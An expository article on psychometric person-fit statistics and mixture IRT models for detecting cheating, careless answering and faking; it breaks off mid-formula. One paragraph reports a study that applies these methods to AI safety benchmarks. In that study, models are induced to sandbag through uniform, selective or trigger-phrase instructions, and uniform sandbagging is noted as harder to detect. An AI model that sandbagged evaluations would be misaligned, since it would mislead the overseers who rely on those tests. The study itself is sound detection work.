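# Person-fit statistics and mixture item response models for detecting aberrant responders

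## Item response models and what counts as an aberrant pattern

Person-fit statistics and mixture item response models are statistical methods for finding people whose answers to a test or questionnaire do not reflect what it should measure. Such people may have copied from a neighbour, ticked boxes without reading, or exaggerated their diligence to get a job. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have been concerned about these answers for about a century. In 1929 Thurstone and Chave, writing on the measurement of attitudes, expected some of their subjects to work carelessly or misread the instructions, and wanted a criterion for removing records that were too inconsistent to use. Rudner and Wright (1995), in *Diagnosing Person Misfit*, quote that passage and remark that a useful criterion has been slow to win general acceptance. In educational testing, such a criterion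 now has a practical use in detecting fraud. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of person fit, cites Wollack and Schoenig, who count person-fit assessment among five statistical approaches to detecting test fraud.

### The model behind both methods

Both methods start from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of each answer from a latent trait of the person and some properties of the item. The latent trait, written θ, is an ability or a level of some personality characteristic that cannot be observed directly. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the theory's foundations to work by Rasch in 1960 and by Lord and Novick in 1968. Large school surveys such as PISA now use IRT to report their results.

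The model that matters most here is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which Birnbaum introduced in 1968. It applies to items with two possible scores, 1 and 0, and it gives the probability of a 1 as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a person has an even chance of passing. The parameter a is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For someone one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of passing is 0.62 if a is 0.5, 0.73 if a is 1, and 0.88 if a is 2. On a personality questionnaire, a 1 means the answer that points towards the trait, so a "difficult" item on a sociability scale is one that only very sociable people endorse.

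If every item has the same discrimination, the 2PL reduces to the Rasch model, and the total score alone determines the estimate of θ, regardless of which items the person passed. When discriminations differ, passing a highly discriminating item counts for more. The curves of two items with different discriminations also cross, so one item can be the easier of the two for weak test takers and the harder for strong ones. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) work this out in detail in *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*. Six items with six different discriminations have fifteen such crossings. "She missed the easy ones" is therefore somewhat ambiguous under the 2PL, though it is clear under the Rasch model.

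A further assumption, local independence, extends the model from single answers to whole patterns. Under this assumption, among people with the same θ, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Answers are correlated in the population as a whole because able people tend to pass both items and weak people neither, but θ is assumed to account for all of that correlation. The probability of a complete pattern is then the product of P for each item passed and 1 − P for each item failed.

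### Same score, different patterns

Take a test of six items that fits the Rasch model with a = 1, and two people who each pass three of them.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty b | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of passing at θ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

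Anna and Ben have the same total score, so they get the same estimate of θ, which is 0. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual responses gives a probability of about 0.22 for Anna's pattern and about 0.000027, or one in 37,000, for Ben's. Anna's pattern is therefore about 8,100 times as likely as Ben's, and under the Rasch model this ratio is the same at every level of θ.

The score report doesn't show which items a person got right. There are 20 ways to get three items right out of six, and the number grows fast with the length of the test. Bracey and Rudner (1992), in *Person-Fit Statistics*, repeat Harnisch and Linn's observation that there are 184,756 ways to get ten items right out of twenty (the 1992 article misprints the number as 194,756).

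An aberrant response pattern is a set of answers that is improbable under the model that fits most respondents. It must be much less probable than the patterns that people at the same trait level usually produce, because a low probability alone is not evidence of aberrance. Anna's pattern is the most likely one for an average person, yet an average person would produce it less than a quarter of the time. On a test of sixty items, ten at each of these difficulties, even the most likely pattern would occur less than once in three million tries.

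The definition also doesn't specify a cause. In *Detection of aberrant item score patterns*, Meijer and Sijtsma (1994) use "aberrant" for patterns that are unlikely given a model or given the answers of the rest of the group. They are explicit that explaining such a pattern requires looking into the person's motives, strategies and background. For example, *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices*, a study of a picture-puzzle test of reasoning, describes a participant who passed the first three of twelve items, failed the next three, passed five much harder ones and failed the last. According to the study, this person probably guessed, luckily or with some insight, on items that were too hard for them. That may be right, but a capable person whose attention wandered for three items could produce the same pattern.

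### Causes and the traces they leave

Carelessness and guessing are the textbook causes of aberrant patterns. Sijtsma and Meijer explain that a careless person fails too many easy items, while a lucky guesser passes too many hard ones. For someone who fails nearly every item, only a success can be unexpected, and for someone who passes nearly every item, only a failure can be. In data from the American national school assessment, Rudner and Wright saw many more able pupils with unexpected failures than weak pupils with unexpected successes, though unfinished tests account for some of the failures. A person who answers at random throughout shows both unexpected failures and unexpected successes, because their chance of success is the same on easy and hard items. On a questionnaire, random answers to differently worded questions about one trait contradict each other.

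Cheating also produces unexpected successes. *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement* (Zickar and Drasgow, 1996) gives the example of an examinee who copies a few answers from an able neighbour while the supervisor is out of the room. ("Appropriateness measurement" is an older name for one approach to person fit.) The copied items stand out because they are above the copier's level, and they may be close together in the test. Advance knowledge of some items produces successes on just those items, whatever their difficulty. If enough people have seen a leaked item, however, the evidence appears in the item rather than in one person's responses, because the item becomes easier for everybody. Chen and colleagues mention changes in an item's estimated parameters as a way to notice a leak.

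Some aberrant patterns depend on the order of the items rather than their difficulty. An examinee who marks the answer to item 10 in the space for item 11, and continues this way, produces an ordinary pattern up to the slip and one close to chance after it. Bracey and Rudner borrow labels from Wright for other cases: "sleepers" grow bored and do badly on later items, "fumblers" do badly at the start because the format confuses them, and "plodders" work so slowly and carefully that they get the early items right but never reach the late ones. If the late items are also the hardest, the plodder's pattern is too orderly. Some disorder is likely under the model, so a long pattern with almost none is also suspicious, but a method that flags only disorder will miss it.

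Faking is different because the person reads the items and answers with a purpose. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, follow a definition of faking as goal-directed behaviour that arises from the person and the situation together and leaves an inaccurate or enhanced impression. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, uses this purpose to distinguish faking from careless responding and unintentional self-flattery. People who fake good, for example to get a job, may give very favourable answers to items whose desirable answer is obvious and ordinary answers elsewhere. People who fake bad, for example to get a diagnosis or compensation, may claim rare and severe problems. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s, has a 64-item scale that counts answers hardly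 anyone in a normal sample gives, and a high score raises doubts about the person's answers.

Some people with aberrant patterns answer honestly but are unlike the majority. An able pupil with an unusual schooling may know the hard material but not some of the easy material, and a patient may suffer badly in one part of life and hardly at all in another. Their unexpected answers tend to cluster by subject matter. Bracey and Rudner describe an experiment in which Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka had two groups of students learn to add signed numbers by different methods and then tested them on addition and subtraction. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but their person-fit values did, because the students had been taught differently and not because anyone had cheated or lost interest.

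*Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 12-item quality-of-life questionnaire given to 394 people treated for Cushing's syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol. Conventional checks on the subscale scores found no outliers, but a person-fit statistic flagged 18 people. Felt and colleagues think these patients' answers deserve a closer look because an unusual combination of complaints may be clinically important. An exam board might instead investigate test-takers flagged in the same way.

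### Selective and uniform distortion

Detecting deliberate distortion depends a good deal on how the person spreads it over the items. Distortion is uniform if it affects all items alike. In the model, the person then answers the whole test as someone with a different θ would. Distortion is selective if it affects only some items, which the person answers using a false θ while using the true one for the rest.

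Anna and Ben illustrate both. Suppose they are both very able, with θ = 2.5, but want to look average. Anna answers every item as an average person would be expected to. Ben deliberately fails the three easiest items, then answers the others honestly, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 of getting them right. Both get the score they wanted. Ben can be detected from his pattern, but Anna's is the one an honest average person would be most likely to produce.

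On personality tests, people distort their answers less on questions an employer could check, such as whether they belonged to a club at school, than on questions nobody can check, such as whether they enjoy talking to people. Zickar and Drasgow point out that this selective distortion, with honest answers to the first kind and flattering answers to the second, produces an inconsistent pattern that a person-fit method may be able to detect.

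The same distinction also applies to testing AI systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treat language models as test takers and the prompts of safety benchmarks as items. To imitate sandbagging, which is an AI system's deliberate misrepresentation of its abilities or dispositions in a test, they told models that they were being evaluated and should therefore behave as cautiously as possible. In the uniform condition, this instruction covered every item. In the selective conditions, it covered only the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only prompts that contained a trigger phrase. They use person-fit statistics for the selective cases. For the uniform cases, they compare the model's estimated θ with an earlier estimate, which an auditor may not have.

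### Error rates and the two families of method

Three quantities describe how well any of these methods works. Power, also called the hit rate or detection rate, is the share of aberrant respondents whom the method flags. The false-positive rate is the share of model-conforming respondents whom it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged respondents who are aberrant. "Aberrant respondents" here means people who copied, faked or answered carelessly, though as Anna's case shows, their answers may not form an aberrant pattern.

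In a study that Zickar and Drasgow cite, the recommended cut-off on an older faking index for the Minnesota inventory caught 92% of people who were feigning mental illness and misclassified 13% of the honest sample. The positive predictive value cannot be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on how many people in the tested population are faking. A statistic's power varies with the type of misfit, the length of the test and the person's trait level, according to *Methodology Review* (2001), a survey of person-fit methods.

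A person-fit statistic measures how well one respondent's pattern agrees with a model or with other respondents' answers. The analyst has to describe normal answering but not the ways people depart from it, so the statistic can flag a single examinee who shifted the answer sheet by one row. A mixture IRT model is fitted to a whole sample to test whether it contains several hidden groups, called latent classes, each with its own item parameters or way of responding. The model also gives each respondent a posterior class probability, which is the probability of belonging to each class given that person's answers. *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models* distinguishes detecting aberrant behaviour from modelling it, and counts mixtures of normal and cheating or hurried respondents as modelling.

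A mixture model is poorly suited to detecting a single examinee with a shifted answer sheet, because one person is too few to form a class. It is more useful when many people depart from the norm in a similar way, as a large group of job applicants might. Earlier models of faking typically assumed that all fakers follow one strategy and differ only in how much they fake. The mixture model in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* allows for groups that fake in different ways.

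## How person-fit statistics are computed

A person-fit statistic turns one person's row of ones and zeros into a single number. Nonparametric statistics compare that row only with the answers of the other people who took the test. Parametric ones also need an item response model and an estimate of the person's θ. Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen (2016) presented *PerFit*, a software package that computes both kinds, because practitioners had no easy way to compute most of them. Its manual, *Package 'PerFit'* (Tendeiro, 2025), lists eighteen statistics published between 1968 and 2008. Many of them differ only in how they weight the items and scale the result.

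Clara, a third test taker, took the same six-item Rasch test on which Anna passed the three easiest items and Ben the three hardest. She passed items 1, 3 and 4, so she also has a score of 3 and an estimated θ of 0, the value at which the model predicts that score. For the group-based statistics, we assume a large comparison group of people of average ability (θ = 0). The proportions who pass each item are then the model's probabilities of passing at θ = 0, which fall from 0.92 for item 1 to 0.08 for item 6.

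### Comparing a person with the group

In the 1940s Louis Guttman described an ideal scale, on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the respondent passes the harder one and fails the easier one. Van der Flier, who studied whether test scores are comparable across cultures, proposed in 1977 to count these errors:

G = Σ X_h(1 − X_e), summed over every pair of a harder item h and an easier item e.

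Here X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the easier item in a pair is the one that more of the group passed. Anna makes no errors. Clara makes two, because she failed item 2 but passed the harder items 3 and 4. Ben makes nine, because for each of the three items he passed, he failed three easier ones.

The raw count G is hard to compare between people with different scores because someone who passes S of n items can make at most S(n − S) errors. On a six-item test, this maximum is 9 for a score of 3 and 5 for a score of 1. Dividing G by the maximum gives the normed count, which runs from 0 to 1. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka's norm conformity index is 1 minus twice the normed count, so it carries the same information on a scale from −1 to 1.

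The normed count can also be written in a form that shows how close it is to its rivals. Give each item a weight w, and add up the weights of the items the person passed. Let M be the largest total that anyone with the same score could have, which comes from passing the easiest items, and let m be the smallest, which comes from passing the hardest. Then

misfit = (M − ΣwX) / (M − m).

If the weights are ranks, from 6 for the easiest item down to 1 for the hardest, this fraction is the normed Guttman count. Clara's ranks add up to 13, M is 15 and m is 6, so her value is 2/9, or 0.22.

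Van der Flier's later statistic, U3, is the same fraction with log-odds as weights: w = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of the group that passes the item. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* uses U3 with these weights, together with G, to look for carelessness, guessing and cheating. The log-odds make errors on very easy and very hard questions count for more, which *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* justifies on the grounds that such errors are less probable. Suppose that 98% of the group pass one item and 88% pass the next, while two neighbouring items further along the test have pass rates of 60% and 50%. Failing the easier item and passing the harder one is one Guttman error in either pair, but the log-odds differ by 1.90 in the first pair and 0.41 in the second, so the first error counts nearly five times as much in U3. In the six-item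 test the log-odds happen to be evenly spaced, so U3 equals the normed count.

Sato's caution index came out of a 1975 Japanese book on tables of students' answers. A simpler idea preceded it. Donlon and Fischer had suggested in 1968 to correlate a person's answers with the proportions p, on the grounds that a low correlation means a poor match with the group. The trouble is that orderly patterns do not all get the same correlation. Anna's is 0.92, but someone who passes only item 1 has an equally orderly pattern and gets 0.60. Sato's index avoids this by comparing the person with a perfect pattern of the same score:

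C = 1 − cov(x, p) / cov(x*, p),

where x is the person's row of answers and x* is the row with the same number of passes, all on the easiest items. C is 0 for every perfectly ordered pattern. It has no fixed upper limit, however, and in 1981 Harnisch and Linn, who were interested in schools with dissimilar curricula, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Their version, C*, is once more the fraction above, this time with w = p. It treats the gap between 98% and 88% exactly like the gap between 60% and 50%.

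Sijtsma's HT, from 1986, takes a coefficient that test developers used for judging items and applies it to people. As Linacre (2012), in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, explains it, HT adds up the covariances between one person's answers and everybody else's, and divides by the largest sum those covariances could have:

HT = Σ cov(x, y) / Σ max cov(x, y), summed over all other people's rows of answers y.

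For two people with given scores, the covariance between their answers is largest when the lower scorer passes no item that the higher scorer fails. HT is close to 0 for random answers and negative for someone whose answers are negatively correlated with the group's. Even Anna's HT is below 1 in the group of average people, because the others make Guttman errors too.

| | Anna (1, 2, 3) | Clara (1, 3, 4) | Ben (4, 5, 6) | Misfit is |
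|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guttman errors, G | 0 | 2 | 9 | high |
| Normed G | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | high |
| U3 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | high |
| Caution index, C | 0 | 0.51 | 2 | high |
| Modified caution index, C* | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | high |
| HT | 0.75 | 0.37 | −0.75 | low |

All these statistics are attractive because they don't require fitting a model or assuming that one holds. But they can't assess a person who passes or fails every item, because that person's answers have no order to examine. Such uniform answers are not rare on questionnaires. The data set that comes with Tendeiro's package leaves out 60 of 866 Dutch adolescents because they gave the same answer to all 28 statements about feelings of inadequacy. The statistics also compare each person only with the group, so if a test leaks to half the group, the cheats' response patterns look more normal.

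A further problem is easy to quantify. From my reading of the formulas, I think it is the most important one.

Most of these statistics do not account for how much disorder is normal on a given test. Suppose the six difficulties ran from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.2, so that the hardest item was barely harder than the easiest. Ben's pattern would still have nine Guttman errors, and his normed count, U3 and C* would still be 1. Yet under the Rasch model, about one in 55 people with a score of 3 would produce that pattern, compared with one in 15,000 on the original test. HT is a partial exception because the other people's answers would also become less orderly, moving Ben's value from −0.75 to about −0.2.

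### Comparing a person with a model

A model supplies the missing expectation. The difference X − P between an answer and the model's probability of a pass is the residual. In the Rasch tradition the usual statistics are outfit and infit, which Wright and his co-authors Stone and Masters set out in books of 1979 and 1982. Both start from squared residuals:

outfit = (1/n) Σ (X − P)² / (P(1 − P))

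infit = Σ (X − P)² / Σ P(1 − P).

The variance of the answer, P(1 − P), is also the squared residual expected under the model. Both statistics therefore average 1 at the true θ for people who answer as the model predicts. Values above 1 mean more disorder than expected, and values below 1 mean less.

Outfit divides each item's squared residual by its expected value before summing, so one very surprising answer can dominate it. Ben had a 92% chance of passing item 1 but failed it, which adds 12.2 to a sum whose expected value for all six items is 6. Infit sums the squared residuals first and then divides the total by its expected value, so any single answer matters less.

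The other line of work began with multiple-choice tests. In 1979 Levine and Rubin wanted to find examinees whose scores were a poor guide to their ability, and one of their measures was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log(1 − P)].

The log-likelihood is −1.5 for Anna, −3.5 for Clara and −10.5 for Ben. These numbers are hard to interpret alone because the expected value depends on the test and the person. For an average person, it is −2.8 on these six items and −28 on sixty items with the same spread of difficulties. For an able person with θ = 2.5, it is −2.0 on the six items.

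Drasgow, Levine and Williams solved this in 1985 by standardizing: they subtracted the expected value and divided by the standard deviation. The result is lz, one of the most popular person-fit statistics. *Simplicity Above Elegance* shows that it has a simpler form than its definition suggests. First collect the terms that contain X:

l = Σ [X log(P / (1 − P)) + log(1 − P)].

To get the expected value, replace each X by its expectation, P. When one subtracts this from l, the terms log(1 − P) cancel and a weighted sum of residuals remains:

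W = Σ (X − P) · log(P / (1 − P)).

Local independence makes the variance of this sum the sum of the separate variances, so

lz = W / √( Σ [log(P / (1 − P))]² P(1 − P) ).

In the example, the log-odds of passing the six items at θ = 0 are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The log-odds for the items Anna passed sum to 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5. The expected total is 3.20, so her W is 1.30, and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.29 gives an lz of 1.0. Clara's total is 2.5, which gives W = −0.70 and lz = −0.5. Ben's total is −4.5, which gives W = −7.70 and lz = −6.0. Low values indicate misfit. Anna's lz of 1.0 is the highest possible for a score of 3 on this test.

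Because the difficulties are one unit apart, each Guttman error lowers the log-likelihood by exactly 1, and lz here is (1.30 − G) / 1.29. Clara's two errors are not unusual, because 27% of people who pass three of these items and whose answers follow the Rasch model make two or more.

In general, lz closely resembles U3, since both add up log-odds over the items a person passed. U3 takes the log-odds from the group and measures the shortfall against the best and worst possible patterns, while lz takes them from the model and measures the shortfall against the variation the model predicts. This is why lz depends on the spread of the difficulties. On the test with difficulties between −0.5 and 0.5, Ben's lz would be −2.6.

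Outfit and infit look different from lz because they contain squares, but an answer can only be 0 or 1, so X² = X. A little algebra then gives

(X − P)² = P(1 − P) + (X − P)(1 − 2P).

Putting this into the two formulas turns them into

outfit = 1 + (1/n) Σ (X − P) · (1 − 2P) / (P(1 − P))

infit = 1 + [Σ (X − P) · (1 − 2P)] / Σ P(1 − P).

Outfit and infit are each a constant plus a weighted sum of residuals, so *Simplicity Above Elegance* counts them as special cases of the class that includes lz, along with two model-based caution indices from Tatsuoka (1984). Ben's outfit is 6.0 standard deviations above its expected value and his infit is 5.8 above, while his lz is 6.0 below.

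The weights still matter for less extreme patterns. From item 4 to item 6, the size of the weight grows by a factor of 5 in lz, about 3.5 in infit and nearly 12 in outfit. The table also includes two patterns on which the three statistics disagree.

| Items passed | Guttman errors | lz | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Anna) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 (Clara) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
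| 1, 2, 6 | 3 | −1.3 | 2.49 | 1.60 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | −1.3 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| 4, 5, 6 (Ben) | 9 | −6.0 | 6.10 | 4.20 |

Someone who passes items 1, 2 and 6 has one very surprising success, while someone who passes items 1, 3 and 5 has a couple of milder surprises. The two patterns are equally probable, so lz is the same for both. The first pattern fits worse according to outfit, and the second fits worse according to infit. An analyst who expects a few lucky guesses on very hard items therefore has some reason to prefer outfit. In informal analyses, Linacre found a correlation of about −0.9 between infit and HT, a group-based statistic.

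All three weights are zero for an item that the person has an even chance of passing, since neither answer would be more surprising than the other. These statistics therefore provide little information on a computer-adaptive test, which picks items close to each examinee's estimated level. Under the 2PL, the log-odds are a(θ − b), so lz gives more weight to items that discriminate well, provided they are some distance from the person's level.

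The calculation also depends on θ, which the analyst has to estimate from the same answers that are being checked. Suppose Ben is an able person with a true θ of 2.5 who failed the easy items on purpose. His lz at θ = 2.5 is −9.3, but his deliberate failures pull the estimate down to 0, where the same answers look less strange and lz is −6.0. A corrected version, lz*, adjusts for the effect of estimating θ on the statistic's null distribution.

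### Finding where the misfit lies

An lz of −3 may come from careless slips on easy items or from lucky guesses on hard ones. To tell these apart, Weiss (1973) and Lumsden (1978) suggested using the person response function, which gives one person's chance of success as a function of item difficulty. The curve should fall as the items get harder, or at least never rise. Trabin and Weiss (1983) interpreted a lowered easy end of the curve as a sign of carelessness, a raised hard end as a sign of guessing, and a steep drop as a sign that the person answers very consistently.

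The person response function only makes sense if the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Under the 2PL, the order generally varies with ability because the items' curves cross. Sijtsma and Meijer therefore define the function for items whose curves do not cross, and use the proportion of people who fail an item as its difficulty. To estimate the function, they sort the items by difficulty, divide them into sets of equal size and calculate the proportion of items the person passes in each set.

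Some rises will occur by chance, so they also give a significance test. In their example, a person passes 3 of the 10 easiest items and 8 of the next 10. If all 20 items were equally hard for this person, every way of distributing the 11 passes would be equally likely, and the chance of three or fewer among the first ten items would be 0.035. The first ten items are easier, so the true chance is smaller, and the rise is significant at the 5% level. The test cannot determine whether it is also significant at the 1% level, because 0.035 is only an upper limit.

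That limit can be very loose. Ben failed the three easiest items and passed the three hardest. There are 20 ways to place three passes among six items, so his limit is 1 in 20, although the Rasch probability is about 1 in 15,000. Because the test doesn't assume a particular model, it ignores how much harder the second group of items is.

The size of the groups also affects detection. When Sijtsma and Meijer simulated careless answers to the five easiest of forty items, splitting the test into halves hid the carelessness almost completely, and groups of five items revealed it most often. An analyst who doesn't know which items might show misfit should try several sizes. Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer later replaced the groups with a smooth curve. Each point on the curve is a weighted average of the person's answers, with the most weight on items of similar difficulty. Tendeiro notes that if the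 averaging range is too narrow, the curve follows every accidental slip, and if it is too wide, the curve flattens and the misfit disappears.

Sijtsma and Meijer see two uses for the function. An examiner who suspects a particular kind of behaviour can test for it directly, for example by looking for too many correct answers on the hard items. An examiner with no such suspicion can first pick out unusual people with an overall statistic and then look at their curves. The horizontal axis is item difficulty, so a loss of concentration near the end of a test shows up at one end of the curve only if the hardest items come last. A rise in the curve may also mean that the items measure more than one trait, in which case there is nothing wrong with the person's answers.

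### Rating scales

Personality questionnaires often offer more than two answers, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In 1991, Molenaar extended the Guttman count to such items by breaking each item into steps. An item scored 0, 1 or 2 has two steps, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. A step is popular if a large share of the group takes it. According to *Careless responding detection revisited*, a Guttman error occurs when someone takes an unpopular step after not taking a more popular one.

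Suppose that 90% of the group score at least 1 on item A and 60% score 2, while 70% score at least 1 on item B and 20% score 2. A person who scores 0 on A and 2 on B has skipped both steps of A and taken both steps of B. This gives three errors, or pairs of steps out of order, because the person skipped the 90% step but took the 70% and 20% steps, and skipped the 60% step but took the 20% step. A person who scores 1 on both items has the same total and no errors. For two steps taken out of four, the formula for two-valued items would allow four errors, but the maximum here is three because nobody can take the second step of an item without the first. In 2008, Emons developed a normed error count and a version of U3 for rating scales.

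The extension of lz is more direct, and Drasgow, Levine and Williams already included it in 1985. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the answers the person chose. Subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation again gives lz. The calculation requires a model that gives a probability for every answer option, such as the graded response model.

Careless answers on a rating scale can look orderly. If a person's probabilities for the five answers to an item are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the middle answer has a log-probability of −0.92, while the expected log-probability is −1.47. Someone who ticks the middle box on a whole page of such items without reading them therefore gets a better lz than an honest respondent would on average. If the items are similar in popularity, that person also makes no Guttman errors.

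## False alarms: null distributions, wrong models and base rates

A low lz is evidence of aberrant responding only if people whose answers follow the model rarely get a value that low. The distribution of a statistic among such people is its null distribution. Analysts have usually assumed that the null distribution of lz is standard normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five per cent of that distribution lies below −1.645 and 1% below −2.326, so these values serve as cutoffs for false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

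Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, point out that the normal curve is the correct null distribution only if the analyst knows everyone's true θ and the test has infinitely many items. Real tests meet neither condition. Estimating θ makes lz flag too few honest people, while having few items makes it flag too many, at least with strict cutoffs. The item model may also be wrong. Even if a statistic has exactly the nominal false-positive rate, most of the people it flags may be honest when few people are aberrant.

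### Estimating θ from the same answers

If Ben is an able person who failed the easy items on purpose, his failures lower his estimated θ and so look less strange than they should. Honest bad luck on easy items has the same effect, and lucky passes on hard items look less surprising because they raise the estimate. As a result, lz varies less among honest people than the normal curve implies, and fewer of them fall below the cutoff. If the cutoff flags only 2% of honest people when the analyst was willing to accept 5%, it misses aberrant people whom a higher cutoff would catch.

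The correction in lz* comes from Snijders, who worked out in 2001 how much variance goes missing. His derivation needs several auxiliary quantities. Sinharay (2026), in the *Corrected Version of "Simplicity Above Elegance"*, gets the same result for long tests by a more direct route. (The corrected version, from October 2026, incorporates a corrigendum to the journal article.)

The starting point is again W, the numerator of lz, with w for the log-odds of passing an item:

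W(θ) = Σ (X − P)w.

The variance that lz uses, Σ w²P(1 − P), is correct for W at the true θ. The analyst, however, computes W at the estimate, θ̂. Let P′ be the slope of P, which is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with θ. If the estimate is slightly too high, each P is too high by about P′ times the error, and therefore

W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ) Σ P′w.

The weights also change with θ, but that change multiplies residuals that average out to zero on a long test.

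The next step is to write the estimation error in terms of the same residuals. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the log-likelihood is flat, and on a long test this implies

θ̂ − θ ≈ (1/I) Σ (X − P)r, where r = P′ / (P(1 − P)).

Here I = Σ P′² / (P(1 − P)) is the information in the test, and 1/I is approximately the variance of θ̂. Substituting the error into the expression for W(θ̂) gives

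W(θ̂) ≈ Σ (X − P)(w − cr), where c = Σ P′w / I.

Given θ, the answers are independent, so the variance of this sum is Σ (w − cr)²P(1 − P). Multiplying out the square and collecting terms leaves

variance of W(θ̂) ≈ Σ w²P(1 − P) − (Σ P′w)² / I.

The subtracted term is the effect of estimating θ, and it can't be negative. The statistic lz* is W(θ̂) divided by the square root of this smaller variance.

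Under the Rasch model, the share of the variance lost is the squared correlation between W and the total score. For a person in the middle of a symmetric test, this correlation is zero, because an extra pass is as likely to be on a surprising item as on an expected one. An able person finds most items easy, so each extra pass tends to raise both the score and W. The table shows the effect for a long Rasch test with equal numbers of items at the six difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5. The last two columns show the percentage of honest people that uncorrected lz would flag.

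| True θ | Variance of lz | Cutoff for 5% | Cutoff for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 1.3% | 0.08% |

Anna, Clara and Ben all have an estimated θ of 0 on a symmetric test, so their lz* is the same as their lz. Snijders had already found in simulations that the variance shrinks more as θ rises from 0 to 2. Sinharay attributes this to the subtracted term in the formula, which is larger for people with more extreme θ because their θ estimates are less precise and more of the weights have the same sign.

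The shrinkage also occurs with personality items. Reise (1995), in *Scoring method and the detection of person misfit*, simulated answers with item parameters from personality scales and found that the variance of lz was significantly below 1 in several conditions. lz had the most power when he estimated θ with the biweight estimator, which gives less weight to items far from the person's estimated level. An able person's failures on very easy items then lower the estimate less, so they remain surprising. However, Gorney and colleagues cite earlier work by Sinharay in which the biweight estimator, used with corrected statistics, raised the false-positive rate above the nominal level.

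### Short tests and a mistaken mean

The correction for estimating θ fixes the variance of lz but not the shape of its distribution. For a person who passes three of the six items in the running example, lz can't be higher than 1.0 but can be as low as −6.0. Its null distribution therefore has a long lower tail, which is the tail the analyst uses to flag responders.

The exact probabilities are easy to calculate here because each extra Guttman error makes a pattern less likely by the same factor. Among honest people with a score of 3, the cutoff of −1.645 flags those with four or more errors, who make up 4.5%, close to the intended 5%. The cutoff of −2.326 flags those with five or more errors, who make up 1.6% instead of the intended 1%. A cutoff of −3.09 flags five in a thousand instead of one. Under the normal curve, the probability of a value as low as Ben's is about one in 800 million,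 but the true probability for people with his score is one in 15,000.

The errors are smaller on tests of realistic length, but they still occur. Sinharay simulated tests of 12, 36 and 72 items under the three-parameter logistic model (3PL), which extends the 2PL by giving each item a minimum chance of being answered correctly by guessing. For each length he generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examinees, none of them aberrant, so every flag was a false positive.

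| Version | 12 items, 1% level | 12 items, 5% level | 72 items, 1% level | 72 items, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lz*, maximum likelihood | 1.7% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| lz*, weighted likelihood, with mean correction | 1.6% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| lz*, weighted likelihood, no mean correction | 1.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The mean correction in the table comes from an inconsistency in Snijders's article. One of his equations implies that W(θ̂) has a mean of zero on long tests. Another gives it a nonzero mean if the analyst estimates θ by a method other than maximum likelihood, such as weighted likelihood. A textbook, several articles and the PerFit package adopted the second version. According to Sinharay, zero is the right mean, so the correction is unnecessary.

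When θ is estimated by weighted likelihood, fixing the mistake by dropping the mean correction from lz* lowers the share of honest examinees flagged at the 1% level on 12 items from 1.6% to 1.2%. The usual lz* with maximum likelihood flags 1.7%, but that figure doesn't show the effect of the correction, which is zero for maximum likelihood. The version without the correction is slightly too cautious at the 5% level, which many people investigating fraud would accept.

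Gorney and colleagues deal with the skewness directly. They simulated a million response patterns for each of the same three test lengths, nine in ten of them without misfit. Uncorrected lz always flagged fewer honest examinees than the nominal level, whereas lz* often flagged more at the 1%, 2% and 5% levels, though not at 10%. The remedy they recommend for levels below 10% is to replace lz* with

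lz* − γ(lz*² − 1) / 12,

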